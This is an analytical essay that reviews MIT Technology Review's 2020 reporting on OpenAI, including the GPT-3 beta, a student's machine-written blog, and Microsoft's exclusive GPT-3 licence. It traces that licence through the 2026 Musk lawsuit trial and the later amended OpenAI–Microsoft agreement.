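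Hao called the results "startlingly impressive". She also saw early signs of more general machine intelligence in one algorithm's ability to handle both text and images. Axios' *Researchers develop AI algorithm that can generate images* (2020) picked up this point two days later.

Only the end of the July story recalled the profile. Hao noted that OpenAI had declined an interview, and included a prediction she had heard Jack Clark make at a policy meeting the year before. Clark had said that in about five years, models would generate five to ten seconds of video from a prompt. OpenAI exceeded that prediction in February 2024, when it showed clips of up to a minute.

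### The student and the fake blog

Hao wrote more about access to GPT-3 in her story of 14 August. She explained that OpenAI had let selected applicants into a private beta, rather than withholding the model or opening it to the public. It wanted their feedback and aimed to sell the technology by the end of the year. People on both sides of the openness debate tended to simplify this arrangement, but Hao described it precisely and without the criticism in her profile.

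The story was about Liam Porr, a computer science student at the University of California, Berkeley, who had applied for access to GPT-3 but did not wait for it. He found a PhD student who was already in the beta and wrote a short script for the student to run. The script gave GPT-3 a headline and an introduction and produced several complete posts. Porr picked one and pasted it into a blog under the name "adolos". He chose self-help and productivity as his subjects because GPT-3 wrote attractive sentences but was bad at logic. He told Hao that it took "maybe a couple of hours" to get from the idea to the first viral post.

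That post reached first place on Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers. Hao reported that only three or four of the dozens of commenters there suspected a machine had written it, and that other users downvoted their comments. The blog drew more than 26,000 visitors in about two weeks, according to The Verge's *A college student used GPT-3 to write fake blog posts*, and gained about 60 subscribers.

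In its headline, the magazine counted those visitors as "tens of thousands" of people fooled. Ben Dickson rightly objected in TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020) that visits and subscriptions do not show that anyone was fooled, and that the votes could have other explanations. A visitor may leave after one sentence, and only about one in 430 subscribed. Hacker News users can vote for a link because they like its headline, which Porr wrote himself, and can vote down an accusation of machine writing because they find it rude.

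The comments are better evidence, since people who comment have more often read at least some of the post. But some readers may have suspected a machine without saying so, and Porr had no human-written blog for comparison. He had also picked a subject that suited the model and chosen the best of several drafts. The experiment shows that GPT-3, with a little human help, could produce a post that a sceptical audience would discuss as if a person had written it, but it gives no usable estimate of how many readers believed a person had.

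Porr's experiment reveals more about OpenAI's control over access. OpenAI had asked applicants how they meant to use GPT-3, but Porr, whom it had not approved, got the model's output almost immediately through a PhD student he knew. The API still let OpenAI close the student's account once it found out, a power it had given up with GPT-2. But it learned of the blog too late to prevent it, and a spammer would have been less likely than Porr to confess. Porr expected a flood of mediocre blog posts, a more mundane danger than the disinformation OpenAI had stressed in 2019.

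### "A parlor trick"

On 25 September, Hao wrote about an Allen Institute model that drew strange, blurry pictures from captions. She began with GPT-3, calling its eloquence "more of a parlor trick" that readers should not confuse with real intelligence. This was a common opinion in 2020. Altman himself had tweeted in July that the hype about GPT-3 was "way too much" and that the model sometimes made very silly mistakes. Hao's remark is now out of date because later models are far more capable.

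Hao added, however, that researchers thought the techniques behind GPT-3 might be the key to more advanced AI, particularly if a model learned from images as well as text. That idea was close to the plan she had reported in February as one of OpenAI's biggest secrets, and it has held up much better than the description of GPT-3 as a parlor trick.

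## September 2020: Microsoft's exclusive licence to GPT-3

Two days before Hao called GPT-3's eloquence a parlor trick, MIT Technology Review reported that Microsoft had secured privileged access to the model. *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model*, which Hao probably wrote, is a four-part brief covering the news, the meaning of "exclusive", the history behind the deal and why it mattered. The magazine quoted no named source. It attributed speculation to "many" people and proposed remedies to "some experts", so readers could not judge who held those opinions or what they knew.

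The magazine gave its own opinion in the subheading, writing that OpenAI "was supposed to benefit humanity" and was now "simply benefiting one of the richest companies in the world". The body of the article is calmer, as it was in the GPT-2 article a year earlier, but this time it supports the headline.

### What Microsoft got

Microsoft and OpenAI announced the deal on 22 September. Microsoft (2020) said, in a post by its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3, use the model in its own products and create new ones with it. OpenAI wrote that it had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft "for their own products and services", but did not use the word "exclusive". It added that the deal had "no impact" on access through its API.

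The companies did not disclose the terms of the licence, as InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* noted, and CNN reported that it was unclear how much exclusivity Microsoft had obtained. Some of the confusion came from the word "exclusive", since an exclusive licence in the strict sense shuts out even the owner, yet OpenAI plainly meant to go on selling access to GPT-3. A Microsoft spokesperson gave the clearest answer, telling The Verge that the licence gave the company unique access to GPT-3's underlying code and the technical advances in it (Statt, *Microsoft exclusively licenses OpenAI's groundbreaking GPT-3 text generation model*).

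MIT Technology Review explained the licence in terms a general reader could follow. Chosen users could still send text to GPT-3 and receive its output, but only Microsoft could "embed, repurpose, and modify the model as it pleases". This was the most useful passage in the article, and it was accurate apart from its loose use of the word "code", which Microsoft's spokesperson also used.

The difference mattered to anyone building a business on GPT-3, because they still depended on OpenAI's rules. Greg Gottesman, managing director of Pioneer Square Labs in Seattle, told GeekWire that his firm was building several prototypes with GPT-3 and hoped the platform would "remain open". OpenAI had said it would, but not for how long or at what price. Microsoft also stood to gain from the API, because OpenAI ran it on Azure and heavier use meant a bigger computing bill.

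### Did the deal benefit only Microsoft?

The companies argued that others would benefit too. Scott wrote that the licence would help Microsoft expand Azure in a way that "democratizes AI technology", and that Microsoft wanted everyone, including researchers and hobbyists, to have access to its AI platform. OpenAI promised that API users could keep using the service as before, and again defended its commercial products as a way to fund its work.

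OpenAI kept its promise about the API, but wider access through Azure took more than a year. In November 2021, Microsoft's *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models* announced a service offering business customers direct use of GPT-3 with added safeguards. The service began with selected customers and approved uses, according to The Batch's *GPT-3 for All*. Microsoft had also put GPT-3 into Power Apps, its tool for building business software, where it turned plain English into computer code. These products benefited Microsoft's customers, but they fell well short of a platform for everyone and gave hobbyists nothing that the API did not already offer.

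The word "simply" was therefore wrong, as the magazine's own explanation of the API shows. People outside Microsoft went on using GPT-3. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told GeekWire that OpenAI was "still working to benefit humanity" and had become more commercial to compete with corporate laboratories. Etzioni, who had questioned the fanfare over GPT-2 in the magazine a year earlier, disagreed. He called OpenAI a for-profit company "for all intents and purposes" and said it should be renamed ClosedAI. GeekWire published both men's views within days. Quoting either man would have improved the magazine's brief, and quoting Domingos would have given readers a reason to doubt the subheading.

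A milder version of the subheading has held up better. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. He confirmed the figures in a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which projected a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion, GeekWire reported. A lawyer for OpenAI's side pointed to the gains of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, telling the jury that it had roughly $200 billion in assets, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. That is close to the value of its roughly one-quarter stake in the company.

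But Nadella also acknowledged that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, and of no grants, research or open-sourced technology it had produced. The partnership had made the nonprofit extremely rich on paper long before then. These figures cover the whole partnership, and nobody has published what either company earned from the GPT-3 licence alone.

### How OpenAI came to license its models

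The magazine's history of OpenAI starts with the "initial billion dollars", a pledge that donors mostly did not pay. Testifying in April 2026, Musk agreed that he had said he would commit up to a billion dollars, but said he had contributed $38 million, Lopatto and Robertson reported from the courtroom for The Verge. He said he had stopped because he lost faith in OpenAI's direction.

The article then raised a more serious charge, that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 partly to preserve the possibility of licensing it. It said "many speculated" about this in 2019 but named none of them. Howard and the magazine had recorded a different accusation that year, that OpenAI wanted publicity.

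The suspicion that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 to sell it later could be right, but it is unproven. Altman sent Musk a four-page term sheet for a for-profit arm in 2018, so OpenAI was already thinking about investors when it withheld the model in February 2019. However, it published the full model's weights nine months later, after announcing its licensing plans. A company saving GPT-2 for sale would probably not have given it away then, although other people's copies had already left OpenAI with little to sell.

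Soon after suggesting a commercial motive for withholding GPT-2, the magazine repeated a finding from Hao's profile that Altman's internal messaging had started to stress commercialisation in the months after Microsoft invested. The paragraph begins with "Indeed", which makes the finding read like confirmation. But what Altman told employees after July 2019 cannot show why OpenAI withheld the model in February. It is better evidence for the magazine's broader point that the licence had been "a long time coming". The article leaves out OpenAI's public statement in July 2019 that it intended to license its technology, which would have supported that point more directly.

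The magazine also predicted that GPT-3 was "only the first" model that OpenAI would license exclusively to Microsoft. This proved right, and the eventual arrangement was broader than a series of single-model licences. Nadella testified that Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, 2021 and 2023, and that each deal combined money with technology, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California. Through the three deals, Microsoft obtained OpenAI's know-how and an exclusive licence to use and commercialise its technology. One early result was Copilot, a programming assistant from OpenAI and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, which used a model based on GPT-3.

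OpenAI still kept the right to commercialise its own technology, just as it had kept the API in 2020. ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells directly to the public, depends on that right. The forecast was correct about Microsoft's privileges, but it would have misled a reader who took "exclusively" to mean that the public would reach OpenAI's later models only through Microsoft. Altman testified that Microsoft could commercialise OpenAI's technology only to the extent that OpenAI did so itself or with other partners. If OpenAI held something back for safety, Microsoft could not sell it either.

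### Who can afford to build AI?

The magazine ended the article by arguing that advanced AI needs so much computing power that increasingly only the wealthiest companies can afford it, which gives them outsize influence over research and over the algorithms "that shape our lives". Some experts wanted the government to give academic laboratories more money, but the United States had struggled with the foresight and coordination this required. OpenAI had seemed to offer an alternative, the magazine wrote, but no longer did.

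The costs support the first step of this argument. InfoQ reported estimates of $4.6 million to $12 million for training GPT-3, and said the supercomputer Microsoft had built for OpenAI had 10,000 graphics processors and more than 285,000 CPU cores. Few university departments could pay for one such training run, let alone the experiments that lead up to it.

The licence did not create this inequality, and cancelling it would not have enabled anyone else to train a GPT-3. But OpenAI could have shared the finished model, which costs far less to run than to train. By giving it to Microsoft alone, OpenAI added a legal barrier to the financial one. OpenAI had argued in June 2020 that an API would reach more people, which is a good answer for a small business that wants a writing tool but a poor one for researchers who want to examine the model's inner workings.

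A Hacker News reader quoted by InfoQ expected the advantage to disappear quickly, with researchers matching GPT-3 within months or a year using smaller, cheaper open models. No language model of GPT-3's size was freely downloadable until July 2022, almost two years after the licence, when an international group of researchers called BigScience published BLOOM. It had 176 billion parameters and was trained on a French public supercomputer. Government money eventually paid for the kind of alternative the magazine had described, but not in the United States.

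Hao still argues that AI concentrates power, but she now puts more weight on who makes the decisions. In *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’* (Cadwalladr, 2026), she called the problem structural. The people who run AI companies make decisions for billions of others who have no formal way to hold them accountable, and replacing a bad leader with a good one would not change that. Her 2020 argument, unlike this one, would no longer apply if computing became cheap, which makes it narrower but easier to test.

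### Musk's post and the 2026 trial

On 24 September 2020, the day after the magazine's article, Musk joined a Twitter thread about the licence. One user wrote that OpenAI was supposed to democratise the technology, and another said it might as well rename itself ClosedAI. Musk replied that the deal did "seem like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

Microsoft's lawyers used that post against Musk in court. He had sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, claiming that they had breached a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit he had funded into a business that enriched them. In November of that year he added Microsoft as a defendant, accusing it of helping them. Microsoft replied that he had three years to sue from the time he knew he had a claim. His claim against Microsoft was therefore too late if he had known of it before 14 November 2021,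 the cut-off date reported by The American Bazaar. He had written the post almost 14 months before that date.

The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Russell Cohen, Microsoft's lead lawyer, used the post in a short cross-examination. Cohen first had Musk acknowledge his earlier testimony that he was "literal" and said what he meant, then showed him the thread. Musk answered that he had meant it at the time, but that Altman had later reassured him that OpenAI was still on mission and free to release its technology to the public. Lopatto and Robertson reported that Musk also recalled telling Altman in 2020 that OpenAI looked "hypocritical" after the Microsoft deal and should at least change its name.

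Nadella's testimony helped Microsoft on the same point. Its lawyers asked him about the 2019 investment, the GPT-3 licence and the 2023 investment, and each time he said Musk had not contacted him to object. Cohen ended his closing argument by telling the jury, "Just remember the tweet", his colleague Jay Jurata recalled in The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026).

Musk said the breach was not complete, or at least that he was unaware of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. His explanation was reasonable up to a point, since someone can complain that a charity is drifting, accept its leader's assurances and decide to sue only when things get much worse. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to end the case early over timing because she considered timing a factual dispute for the jury, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations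 that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and said a substantial amount of evidence supported it (Michigan Public, 2026). Cohen had used the post to defend Microsoft, but it is hard to tell how much it contributed. Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* (2026) attributed Microsoft's win to the failure of the main claim against OpenAI, whereas Daily Journal reported that the claim against Microsoft was also filed too late.

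The jury answered only questions about time limits, as The Decoder (2026) noted from the verdict form, so the verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, stressed that there was no finding on breach of charitable trust. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "substantive", but he meant that Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor. Even if true, that concerns Musk's conduct rather than OpenAI's. Musk said he would appeal, and by 22 May he had asked the court for permission to do so before it dealt with his remaining claims.

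The testimony reveals more than the verdict about whether Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI. Nadella told the jury that Microsoft had broad access to OpenAI's technology but not operational control, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2026). Even so, the three deals had given Microsoft a great deal of influence for an outside investor, with the right to place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI and to take part in "major decisions" affecting how it commercialised its technology.

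Microsoft depended on OpenAI too. Nadella testified that Microsoft had been outsourcing much of its core development and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". In an April 2022 email, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, referring to the PC partnership that had left Microsoft stronger than IBM. Musk's word was too strong. Each side feared relying on the other, and in September 2020 Microsoft had yet to gain most of its rights or make most of its investment.

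A few days after the trial ended, Hao discussed it in a London interview published as *I Saw Up Close The Dark Reality Of OpenAI's Race To Create God*. The interviewer wrote that she felt "vindicated". Hao herself made the more modest and defensible claim that it was "good to see lots of what I had discovered being laid out". The trial brought out documents and sworn testimony about OpenAI's search for money and its growing ties to Microsoft, both of which she had reported on early. The verdict did not vindicate her, since OpenAI won and the jury never reached the question of its mission.

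### The end of exclusivity

By then, Microsoft had given up its exclusive licence. On 27 April 2026, the day the trial began, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published the same summary of an amended agreement. Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they will normally appear on Azure first.

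Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share until 2030, up to a total that GeekWire, citing The Information, put at $38 billion. Microsoft remains a major shareholder. Under the new terms, OpenAI can offer other companies the kind of access that only Microsoft had in 2020, but it does not have to publish any model's weights.
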